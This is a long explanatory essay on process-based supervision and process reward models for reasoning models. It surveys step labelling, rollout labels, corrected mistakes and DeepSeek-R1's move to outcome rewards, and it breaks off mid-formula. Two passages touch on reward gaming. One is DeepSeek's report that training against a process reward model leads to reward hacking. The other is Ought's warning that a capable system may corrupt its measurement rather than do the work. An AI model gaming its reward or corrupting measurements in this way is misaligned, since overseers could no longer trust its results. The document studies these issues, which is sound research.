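# Process-based supervision when a model breaks down the task inside one response

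## What step-by-step supervision assumes, and what a reasoning model does in one response

Process-based supervision trains and checks AI systems by judging each step or subtask on the way to an answer. Much of the early work on it for language models dates from 2022 and 2023, when a model usually wrote a solution as a short sequence of steps, or a program split a larger task into parts and called the model once for each. Either way, a person or a program could check one piece before asking for the next. Reasoning models are language models trained to write extended reasoning before they answer. Within one response, such a model divides the problem, tries an approach, makes mistakes and goes back. Researchers disagree about whether a score for each step is still meaningful for such a response.

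Outcome supervision gives feedback only on a model's final result, while process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps leading to it. If a model makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out, outcome supervision gives it full marks, while process supervision penalizes both errors. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claimed that process supervision has the further benefit of directly training a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans". In practice, people cannot grade everything a model writes, so developers train a second model to predict the grades. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

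### What a step score is for

Developers put step scores to three different uses, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

The score can serve as a training reward, which changes the model. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and gave the model a reward at the end of each step instead of once at the end of the response. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. The same training with an outcome reward model reached 81.8%, so the step-level signal accounts for 2.3 points of the gain.

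The score can also guide a search without changing the model. A program uses it to choose among the model's complete solutions, or to decide which unfinished ones to continue and which to drop.

Finally, readers can use the score as an audit to judge whether to trust the reasoning behind an answer that looks right. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their "trace error rate" is the share of problems with a correct final answer in which the model made at least one bad step. A model trained only on final answers and a model trained to imitate human solutions got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The human raters often disagreed, and the ranges around the two trace error rates overlap widely, but the comparison shows why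 final-answer accuracy cannot replace an audit.

### Ought's case for supervising process

Process-based supervision got its name in AI safety from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. Ought observed that people often trust a result before they have seen any outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Ought wanted AI systems to earn trust in the same way, and used literature review as its example. Someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements can clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study had similar participants and was a randomised trial, discard the studies that fail, and combine the rest. A person can judge each step without knowing what effect the supplements will have.

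The plan therefore depends on solving what Ought called the fundamental problem of reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks". This approach is called factored cognition, which means solving a task by splitting it into subtasks that can each be done and judged without seeing the whole task. Once someone has split the task, people can demonstrate each subtask or grade attempts at it.

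Ought gave two reasons for process-based supervision, one about capability and one about safety. First, outcome data for a thirty-year forecast or a policy decision is expensive or impossible to collect, so a method that needs outcomes will make AI good at persuading people in short conversations long before it is good at long-range planning. Second, any measurable outcome is a proxy for what people want, and for a capable enough system trained on that proxy, corrupting the measurement will eventually be easier than doing the work. There is less opportunity for such corruption if people understand every component's role and developers build and judge each component by how well it fills that role.

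Both reasons depend on the components keeping their roles, and Ought acknowledged that they easily lose them. A developer starts with a meaningful decomposition, then trains the whole system to raise one overall metric, and before long nobody can interpret the parts in isolation. Ought's example was MuZero, a game-playing system with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because training optimised all the components jointly to predict reward, that component need not represent anything a person would recognise. A reader of the forum version of Ought's essay added that whoever maintains such a system will be under strong pressure to train it end to end and has little reason to resist.

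In its 2022 essay, Ought allowed that the system could split up the task itself, on the fly, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all". This matters more now that reasoning models split problems this way. But Ought assumed that the split would itself be a piece of work that someone could inspect and grade.

### Human labels for each step

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something false, or if nobody could still reach the correct solution without undoing that step. Every step before the first major mistake was labelled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labelled "incorrect". Under this first-error rule, the label on step 5 shows whether all of the first five steps are free of major mistakes. The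 annotators produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The researchers first trained their model to put each step on a new line so that a program could split up the solutions. Human labellers then marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but had no reference solution, because the researchers wanted to avoid biasing them towards one route. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000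 problems.

Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM they trained on these labels by having it choose among many solutions that the model wrote for each of 500 held-out problems. The chosen solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The large PRM and the outcome reward model had been trained on different data, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, with the large PRM standing in for the human labellers. Process supervision did better there too. The team deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the best-known result in favour of step-level supervision is about choosing among finished solutions. It does not show what happens when a model is trained with the PRM's scores as its reward.

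### How a PRM scores a step, and how rollouts replace the labellers

The usual form of the calculation, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write it, is

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

Here x is the question, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the trained network, and σ maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. The formula uses nothing after step t. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores together and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps that score 0.95 each give a product of about 0.60. If one step scores 0.05, the product cannot exceed 0.05, whatever the model writes afterwards.

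A PRM predicts a grade, which can be wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts PRMs with programmatic checks, which need no labelled steps and either pass or fail.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues labeled steps automatically. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they cut a solution after step t, had a second model (the "completer") finish it eight times, and compared the eight answers with the known one. These sampled completions are called rollouts. Under "hard" estimation, the step is labeled 1 if any rollout reaches the correct answer. Under "soft" estimation, the label is the fraction of rollouts that do. If three of the eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The step value is the change a step makes to the probability of success. If half the rollouts started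 before the step succeed, and a quarter of those started after it do, the step value is −0.25.

Developers can produce such labels for hundreds of thousands of solutions, but the labels mean something different from a labeller's mark. A false statement gets a hard label of 1 if the completer can recover from it even once, and a stronger completer will recover more often. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance. Ought wanted to supervise process because outcomes are often unavailable, but a rollout label is an outcome measurement assigned to a step. Developers also rely on outcomes when they apply PRMs to agents that act in software or on the web. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of a single action in these settings is not clear-cut, and that developers have to estimate it from what eventually happens.

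### Four assumptions

Human labels and rollout labels serve the purposes above only if four things hold, at least roughly.

Step-by-step supervision assumes that the work can be divided into steps, each of which can be right or wrong. In Ought's plan, the design of the task set the boundaries between steps. Lightman and colleagues used line breaks as boundaries, and had to train the model to produce them.

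Step-by-step supervision assumes that a judge can assess each step from the information available. A process reward model (PRM) has the question and the steps so far. Human labellers have usually had more. OpenAI gave them the final answer, and DeepMind gave them a full reference solution.

The first-error rule and the product of scores both assume that a solution cannot recover from a bad step. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) makes this assumption explicit. It notes that earlier work had never formally defined the correctness of a step, and it proposes two axioms: a solution whose steps are all correct has a correct answer, and a solution with any incorrect step has an incorrect answer.

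Step-by-step supervision assumes that the step being judged helps to produce the answer. If a model would have given the same answer without the step, approving the step is no reason to trust the answer. In *Iterated Decomposition*, a later paper from Ought, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) conceded that nobody can verify this assumption for a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes on its way to an answer. They could verify it when one call to the model wrote the reasoning and another had to answer from that reasoning alone.

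### Search moves inside the response

In 2023, an outside program usually managed the search through alternatives. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) treats a problem as a tree in which each node is a partial solution. The program asks the model for possible next steps, has an evaluator rate the new partial solutions, and decides which to continue. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes how the program returns to an earlier node when a path fails and calls the model again with a different prompt. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) reduce a PRM's role in this search to two operations: stopping an attempt that isn't making progress, and resetting to an earlier state that looked promising. A program can run any tree search with these two operations.

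This arrangement fits the first three assumptions well. The program sets the boundaries, the evaluator rates exactly the text the search will continue from, and a rejected branch is discarded, so nothing later can reverse the rejection.

Xiang and colleagues then argue for moving the whole search into the model. An outside program may explore near-identical branches repeatedly, whereas a model that searches within its own response can see all its earlier attempts. They also hoped that a model trained this way would discover search methods that no programmer had written. They further argue that written solutions, such as those in textbooks, leave out the experiments that led to them. The "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad has a solution of a few sentences, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it, and they did so by experimenting with the geometry.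 PRMs learned to grade textbook-style solutions, but a reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, also includes the experiments.

The change reached the public in September 2024 with o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning had taught the model to correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones, and try a different approach when the current one was failing. The outside program used to do these jobs. OpenAI also chose to hide the raw reasoning and show users a model-written summary, so outside graders can't see the steps.

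*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and the use of a required format, with no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The training algorithm scored each response by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and all follow the format, each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This score applies to the entire response, so a mistake and the sentence that corrects it receive the same credit. Accuracy on AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began checking its work and exploring alternatives "within each response". In one published example, the model squares both sides of an equation,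 continues for several lines, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation.

Training of this kind strengthens some habits more than others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for verification, backtracking (abandoning or correcting an earlier part of the reasoning and continuing from a different point), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. They trained two small models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to hit a target. Qwen, which already showed these habits, reached about 60% accuracy, and Llama, which mostly lacked them, reached about 30%. When the researchers first trained Llama on example traces that displayed the habits, it caught up. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, though a grader looking for correct solutions would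 have rejected them. The experiment covers one game and two small models, so it is suggestive at most. Grading steps is also complicated by a change in what Qwen wrote during training. Early on it wrote out its checks, noting for instance that a product was too high, but later it tried combinations until one worked, without writing any evaluation.

When an outside program manages the subtasks, it receives each finished piece of work and can score it, replace it or refuse to continue. A reasoning model goes from the question to the answer without returning any intermediate work, so there is no checkpoint between subtasks. A developer can still interrupt it at any word or divide the trace afterwards, but the grader then chooses where each piece begins and ends, and may cut in the middle of an idea that the model is about to drop. There are also far more pieces. Wang and colleagues trained their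 models on sequences of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 32,768, and later 65,536.

### A short trace

Real traces are too long to print, so this example is made up. In it, a model works out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both.

- Step 1. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 multiples of both.
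- Step 2. So the count we want is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.
- Step 3. That means 53 of the numbers fail the condition.
- Step 4. Wait, the 6 shared numbers should not count at all, so they must leave both counts.
- Step 5. The count is 33 + 20 − 12 = 41.

The answer, 41, is right. Step 2 makes an ordinary mistake by giving 47, the number of integers divisible by 3 or 5 or both, which is the answer to a slightly different question. Step 3 subtracts correctly but uses a wrong figure, so it misses the true number of integers that fail the condition, which is 59.

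Step 4 is awkward to classify because it checks a result and then changes course in the same sentence. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which sorts the steps of traces by type, counts the check as verification and the change of course as backtracking. Dividing the trace differently would have made Step 4 into two steps. Step 5 takes its numbers from Step 1 and its correction from Step 4. Neither the 47 nor the 53 enters the final sum, although Step 4 corrects the formula in Step 2 and would make little sense without it.

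## The view that steps can still be graded if later corrections count

The trace about multiples of 3 and 5 ends with the right answer, yet the first-error rule counts four of its five steps as wrong. Several groups that build PRMs see this as a fault in the labels, not in the idea of grading steps. They hold that a step that corrects a mistake is itself correct, so a PRM trained on labels that reflect this should be able to grade the traces of reasoning models.

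The first-error rule rests on a property that Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, call error monotonicity. They label prefixes, meaning the question and all the steps so far, instead of single steps. Let y(τ:ₜ) be 1 if the first t steps of a solution τ contain a logical error, and 0 if they do not. Then

y(τ:ₜ₊₁) ≥ y(τ:ₜ)

Another step can change the label from 0 to 1 but never back. This is true by definition if the label only records whether the text contains a mistake, since the mistake stays on the page. It becomes a problem when a PRM treats the label as a judgment of whatever the model writes next. Jia and colleagues justify this by saying that later steps inherit the error. In the example, that is true of Step 3 but not of Step 5, which uses neither wrong figure. The main text of their paper sets aside solutions in which the model corrects itself.

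In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured the harm this assumption does. They assembled two sets of solutions that all reach the right final answer. In one set every step is correct, and in the other the model makes a mistake and later corrects it. They checked how often three public PRMs judged the solutions in each set correct.

| PRM | Solutions without mistakes | Solutions with corrected mistakes |
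|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The Qwen model's score of 0.88 is less reassuring than it looks, because every solution in both sets is correct and a PRM that approved everything would score 1.00. On a separate test of single steps, the Qwen PRM approved 97% of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it approved were wrong.

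### Two rules for the steps after a mistake

Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error rule with two rules for the steps that follow a mistake. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on the mistake and neither corrects it nor introduces a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or introduces a new, error-free approach. A step that contains its own error is always wrong, and the last step is right only if its answer matches the known answer.

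OpenAI's o1 applied these rules. Given the problem, the known answer and the divided solution, it marked each step 0 (wrong) or 1 (right) and gave a short reason. In one published example, a model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In Step 5 it divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Step 6 uses that figure to rank the runners, so o1 marked it wrong, although the three other speeds calculated in that step are about right. Steps 7 and 8 both open with "Wait", but Step 7 repeats the bad ranking and Step 8 wrongly confirms the 0.625 by dividing 2.5 by 4. o1 marked both wrong. Step 9 finally corrects the division, and o1 marked it and the next two steps right. A step that rechecks earlier work therefore gets credit only if it corrects the mistake.

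Yang and colleagues trained a PRM of 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million samples labelled this way. They tested it on the steps of 800 solutions, using F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of approved steps that are right) with recall (the share of right steps that the PRM approves). The new PRM scored 0.828, against 0.768 for the best of five others. However, the test favoured the new PRM, because the test labels follow the two new rules and o1 helped to produce both the test and training labels, though human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements.

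Next, each PRM chose one of 64 solutions to each problem. On MATH500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out, the new PRM chose a correct solution 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the runner-up. On AIME 2024, it tied with the Math-Shepherd PRM at eight of the 30 problems (26.7%). When the PRMs instead guided the search by picking the best of eight candidates for each step, the new PRM's lead on MATH500 shrank to one percentage point.

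These choices are weak evidence of how well the PRM grades the middle steps. Yang and colleagues scored each solution by its last step alone. Multiplying all the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, would give a low score to any solution that contains a corrected mistake. But the label on the last step depends on whether the answer is right, so choosing among 64 solutions mostly tests how well the PRM predicts a right answer.

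A further experiment weakens the case for labelling the later steps. Yang and colleagues trained another PRM on the same solutions but used the labels only up to the first mistake. It chose correctly on 78.0% of the MATH500 problems, against 79.2% for a PRM that also learned from the later labels. When they added solutions until both PRMs had the same number of labelled steps, the difference on MATH500 disappeared, though on AIME 2024 the PRM with the later labels still led by seven problems to five. Much of the benefit thus came from getting more labels out of each solution. The comparison PRM had no labels for the later steps, so the experiment does not test the effect of labelling them all as wrong.

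Traces from an actual reasoning model provide better evidence for the view. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on R1's output, wrote candidate solutions to the AIME 2024 problems, and Yang and colleagues kept ten per problem, at most two of them correct. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 53.3% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for the best baseline. When they divided the traces at blank lines instead of at reflective words, the figures were 50.0% and 33.3%. The PRM's lead over the baseline average also grew with the amount of reflective wording, from 0.4 points on GSM8K to 8.0 on AIME. But AIME problems are also harder and have longer solutions, so this trend does not isolate the effect of corrections.

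Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the data and computing power to test the method more broadly, and that the labels can be no better than the judge that produces them.

### When a rollout repairs the mistake

Rollout labels go wrong for a different reason. Suppose a developer cuts the example trace after Step 2, where the count is 47, and has a completer finish it eight times. If five of the eight completions correct the mistake and reach 41, Step 2 gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.625, even though the step is wrong. A weak completer might also fail every time from a correct step, which would give that step a 0.

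Yang and colleagues measured how far the label depends on the completer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same example traces and had both label every step in 1,000 solutions. The hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions got longer. The method also takes a lot of compute for long traces. Labelling about a million steps with eight completions each took roughly 23,000 GPU-hours. A PRM trained on those labels was worse at choosing solutions than one trained on o1's labels for the same solutions (76.0% against 78.6% on MATH500).

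A rollout label can still be a good estimate of the chance of success, but it is a bad estimate of whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats correctness as a property of the reasoning itself, which should not change with the model that finishes it. Its method keeps the rollouts, but a language model checks each completion that reaches the right answer. If a later step explicitly revises or rejects the step under test, the completion counts as a failure for that step. In the example, all five successes depend on correcting Step 2, so its hard label drops from 1 to 0. Completions that start after Step 4 have nothing to correct, so that step keeps its label of 1.

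Xie and colleagues compared the new labels with the human ones in PRM800K. F1 rose for every generating model they tried, by 3.3 to 16.4 points when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter model. Roughly three in ten of the new labels still differed from the human ones.

To reduce the remaining noise, they used the PRM to revise its own training data. After a first round of training, the PRM scored every step again. Wherever its score differed from the label by more than a set threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then restarted training. They ran three rounds of this. Their main test was ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. Its F1 combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. The average F1 rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 after the relabelling and 57.4 after the three rounds. Qwen's own PRM, trained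 on nearly twelve times as many samples, scored 73.5.

In one of their cases, a solution that looks for the prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after relabelling and to 35.8 after the extra rounds.

Both tests concern finding the mistake. PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first bad step, and ProcessBench marks nothing after it, so neither can be used to test whether the PRM recognises a correction. The method also needs explicit corrections. Gandhi and colleagues found that, during training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and simply moved on to the next attempt. A judge that looks for an explicit revision could miss such a repair and leave the wrong step labelled as good.

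### Solutions that can recover, and methods that rule it out

Some recent PRMs still assume that a solution cannot recover. In conditional reward modelling, the method of Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, the PRM estimates a probability h(t) for each step. This is the probability that step t puts the solution in a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still on course after step t is

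S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards for a whole solution add up to log S. Each factor 1 − h(t) is at most 1, so S can never rise.

The definition is compatible with backtracking, because under it a solution that recovers was never in a wrong state, but it then loses most of its usefulness. If a model can always start again, almost every step before the final answer is recoverable, so h(t) should stay near zero almost to the end, however many false statements the model makes along the way.

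The method nevertheless works well on the solutions its designers tested. Zhang and colleagues used it in beam search, where a program extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the best scores. With the largest search budget and a 7-billion-parameter PRM, accuracy on MATH500 was 64.1%, compared with 61.1% for the best of four alternatives. When they used the method as a training reward, the model used reflective phrases more often, so the assumption did not stop it from looking back over its work. However, the solutions in the search test came from ordinary language models rather than reasoning models.

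Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, add a way back. They call a solution valid at step t if the reasoning it currently relies on has no unresolved error. For each step the PRM estimates a break probability bₜ, that the step makes a valid solution invalid, and a repair probability ρₜ, that it makes an invalid solution valid again. If gₜ is the probability that the solution is valid after step t, and g₀ = 1, then

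gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)ρₜ

Suppose a PRM gives Step 2 of the example a break probability of 0.9, Step 4 a repair probability of 0.9, and sets all the other probabilities to 0.05. The five values of g are then 0.95, 0.10, 0.14, 0.91 and 0.87. If every repair probability is instead zero, the formula becomes Zhang and colleagues' product, and g ends at 0.08 even though the trace reaches the right answer.

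Human labels that stop at the first mistake make it hard for a process reward model (PRM) to learn when a later step corrects an error. Gan and colleagues therefore trained on a fifth of PRM800K mixed with three times as many solutions labeled only by whether the answer was right. If the PRM detects an early mistake in a solution with a right answer, it can fit both facts only by treating some later step as a correction.

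The researchers tested what the repairs contribute by setting all repair probabilities to zero and training again. Average accuracy in beam search, where the PRM has to judge unfinished work, fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. Accuracy in choosing among finished solutions fell less, from 74.4% to 73.6%.

One of their comparisons used solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A single attempt was right 51.6% of the time. When a PRM trained only on human step labels chose among 8 to 128 attempts, the chosen answer was right 46.0% of the time, less often than a single attempt. Conditional reward modelling reached 52.1% and Gan and colleagues' method 63.3%. But a model trained only on whether the final answers were right reached 62.4%, so nearly all of the improvement over the older PRM was available without step labels or repair probabilities.

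It is also somewhat unclear what the repair probabilities measure. The influence of the previous state on the next one is 1 − bₜ − ρₜ, which is 0.9 for Steps 1, 3 and 5 in the illustration but had a median of 0.092 in the trained PRM. At a typical step, then, the PRM gives almost the same score whether the solution was valid or invalid just before. An ordinary step with a low break probability therefore usually has a high repair probability, even with nothing to repair. Gan and colleagues did find generally higher repair probabilities where another language model had identified a recovery, so the probabilities give some information about corrections but do not detect them reliably.

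### Grading only the claims still in force

Learnable credit assignment, the method of Jia and colleagues, needs no step labels at all. The PRM gives each prefix an error probability pₜ, and training compares a weighted sum of these with a single fact, whether the final answer was wrong:

P = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Prefixes with a high error probability get more weight, and α controls how much more. For three prefixes with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, P is 0.87 if α is 0.2 and 0.52 if α is 1. Taking the maximum, on the idea that a solution is only as good as its worst prefix, failed in practice because the PRM learned to give almost every prefix a value near zero and to evaluate only the last one, which made it an outcome reward model. With the weighted sum, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 38.1 for the best competing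 method.

In this kind of training, a trace that corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer gets a misleading label, because the label implies that no prefix contains an error. Jia and colleagues tested a mild form of the problem by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and leaving the label unchanged. The average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But far more than 20% of a reasoning model's traces could contain corrected mistakes.

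In an appendix, Jia and colleagues propose dropping error monotonicity for such traces. They represent the reasoning as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and arrows run from each node to the nodes that follow from it. The graph contains an error if any node is false or does not follow from the nodes that lead to it. If the model only adds nodes, an error is permanent, as before. When the model retracts a claim, its node is removed, which can remove the error too. After each step, a PRM would score the graph, rewritten as text without backtracking. A fall in the error probability would mean that the step improved the reasoning, and a rise would mean that it made the reasoning worse.

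Applied to the example trace, the three schemes give these labels:

| Step | First-error rule | Propagation and cessation | Error in the graph (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts of 33, 20 and 6 | right | right | 0 |
| 2. The count is 47 | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 3. So 53 numbers fail | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| 4. "Wait", the 6 must leave both counts | wrong | right | 0 |
| 5. The count is 41 | wrong | right | 0 |

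After Step 3, the graph holds the three counts from Step 1, the 47, and the 53 derived from the 47. Step 4 withdraws the reasoning behind the 47, which also removes the 53 because nothing else supports it, and everything left in the graph is true. If each step is graded by how it changes the graph, Step 2 makes it worse, Step 4 reverses that, and the other steps are neutral. Step 3 is therefore not penalized for a mistake it only passed on, whereas grading by error propagation marks it wrong.

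This is the most exact statement of what the view needs, but it is a proposal without an experiment. Jia and colleagues say only that their PRM "could in principle" be used this way. Building the graph is hard because step 4 mentions neither 47 nor 53, so a person or a model has to work out that both are gone. The PRM would then grade the rewritten version, so it would miss any mistake that the rewriter had corrected without saying so.

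### Separate treatment for the trace and the final response

Many reasoning models write a long trace and then a short final response that sets out the solution in order. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, found that existing PRMs handle the response better than the trace. In one test, they used PRM scores to choose 1,000 of 59,000 outputs by Google's Gemini as training examples for a 14-billion-parameter model. The model scored 68.4% on MATH500 when trained on randomly chosen examples and 67.8% when the Math-Shepherd PRM chose them. When Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM chose them, the model scored 77.0% if the PRM read the traces and 77.8% if it read only the final responses. Examples chosen by people gave 78.8%.

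Zou and colleagues blame the form of the traces, which branch, return to earlier steps and hang together less well than a finished answer. Their own PRM uses the final response as a guide to the trace. In its training data, the grade for a trace step combines three scores:

- how similar in meaning the step is to the matching step of the final response;
- how sound OpenAI's GPT-4o finds the step, given the problem, the earlier steps and the final response;
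- how well the step fits the one before it, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

The largest of the three gets the most weight. The output as a whole is also graded. A language model extracts the general strategy, a second model tries the problem several times with that strategy, and the grade is the share of attempts that succeed. Examples picked by the finished PRM raised the 14-billion-parameter model to 84.8% on MATH500, six points higher than with human-selected examples.

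That is a strong result for choosing training examples, but the method leaves the question of corrections mostly unanswered. The PRM takes the final response as an input, so it can grade a trace only after the model has finished, too late to stop a bad line of work. Two of the three scores also penalize exploration, because an abandoned attempt has little in common with the final response and a change of approach fits poorly with the step before it. Zou and colleagues included GPT-4o's score partly to keep useful but untidy steps from being graded too low. The similarity score also rates a step that resembles a wrong final response as highly as one that resembles a right one. The formula pairs the steps of the trace with those of the response one by one, which assumes that both have the same number of steps.

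### Steps that assert nothing

Much of a trace, such as "Let me try another way", makes no claim that could be true or false. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers a neutral mark, but a scheme with only right and wrong has no suitable label for such sentences.

Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, the sentence's label depends on the steps around it. After a series of correct steps, it is right because it contains no error. After a mistake, it is wrong on a strict reading, because it neither corrects anything nor presents a new approach yet, and the step that follows gets the credit. But if the program that divides the trace joins the sentence to the new approach, the combined step is right, so the label also depends on where the program divides the trace.

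The graph of claims handles empty steps better than two-valued labels do. A sentence that neither adds nor withdraws a claim leaves the graph unchanged, so the step is neutral. A sentence that withdraws a false result removes the error from the graph and gets credit for the correction. Builders of process reward models (PRMs) can fairly answer that empty steps are a problem for two-valued labels, not for step grading in general.

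These grading methods are less useful for dead ends, because none of them distinguishes a sensible decision to stop from wasted effort. Suppose the model in the example had begun by listing the qualifying numbers one at a time, reached 30 without a mistake, and then abandoned the list and used the formula. Every statement in the list is true, so the first-error rule, the two rules for later steps and the graph would all pass the whole attempt. They would also have passed it if the model had continued the list to 100.

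Grading by the graph can even favour withdrawing claims for no reason. If the model reaches 41, decides that this looks too low and withdraws it, the graph still contains no errors because the remaining claims are true. A model that withdrew everything except the premises would also have an error-free graph, but it wouldn't have an answer. Correctness labels show which claims in a trace still stand, but not whether the model was wise to drop the others. That depends on how likely the model was to succeed before and after it dropped them, which step value measures.

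## The view that rewarding the final answer is enough

When only the final answer is rewarded, no one has to decide how to grade an abandoned attempt. If abandoning it helps the model reach the right answer, the reward reinforces that decision along with the rest of the response. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and other groups have since argued that a reasoning model doesn't need a separately trained judge of its steps. Their argument is about performance, whereas some researchers leave the reasoning unrewarded for safety reasons.

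### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in R1's development but dropped them. The supplement to its *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives three reasons in a section called "Unsuccessful Attempts". First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, since labels from models may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, training against a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model learns to write whatever the PRM scores highly, whether or not it is good. Developers then have to retrain the PRM, which takes more computing power and complicates training.

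DeepSeek conceded that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but said that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small relative to the extra computation. It gave no figures for this, and it added that its own failures do not prove the approach unworkable. This is one company's informed engineering judgement.

DeepSeek's supplement also explains why long traces are hard to score midway. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network, called the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. But a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it has written, which makes the reward hard to predict at that point. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has no value model and compares whole responses to the same question with one another.

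In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when the parameter λ had its usual value of 0.95. With λ at 1.0, PPO did almost as well as GRPO. At that setting, PPO credits each token using the actual final reward and ignores the value model's later predictions, so the result fits DeepSeek's explanation.

DeepSeek's attempt to train with Monte Carlo tree search, the search method behind the Go program AlphaGo, failed because of a similar problem. The model marked the steps of its answers with tags, a value model guided the search through them, and DeepSeek trained both models on the results. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each step, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also so hard to train that repeated rounds of search and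 training did not keep improving the model.

### How much outcomes reveal about steps

DeepSeek's difficulties were practical. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* whether learning from outcomes also needs far more data in principle. They describe a task as having a horizon of H steps. At each step the model is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward. Process data include every reward, whereas outcome data include only the total.

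Their method recovers the missing step rewards from the totals. From a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the function r that minimises

Σ (r(τ) − R)²

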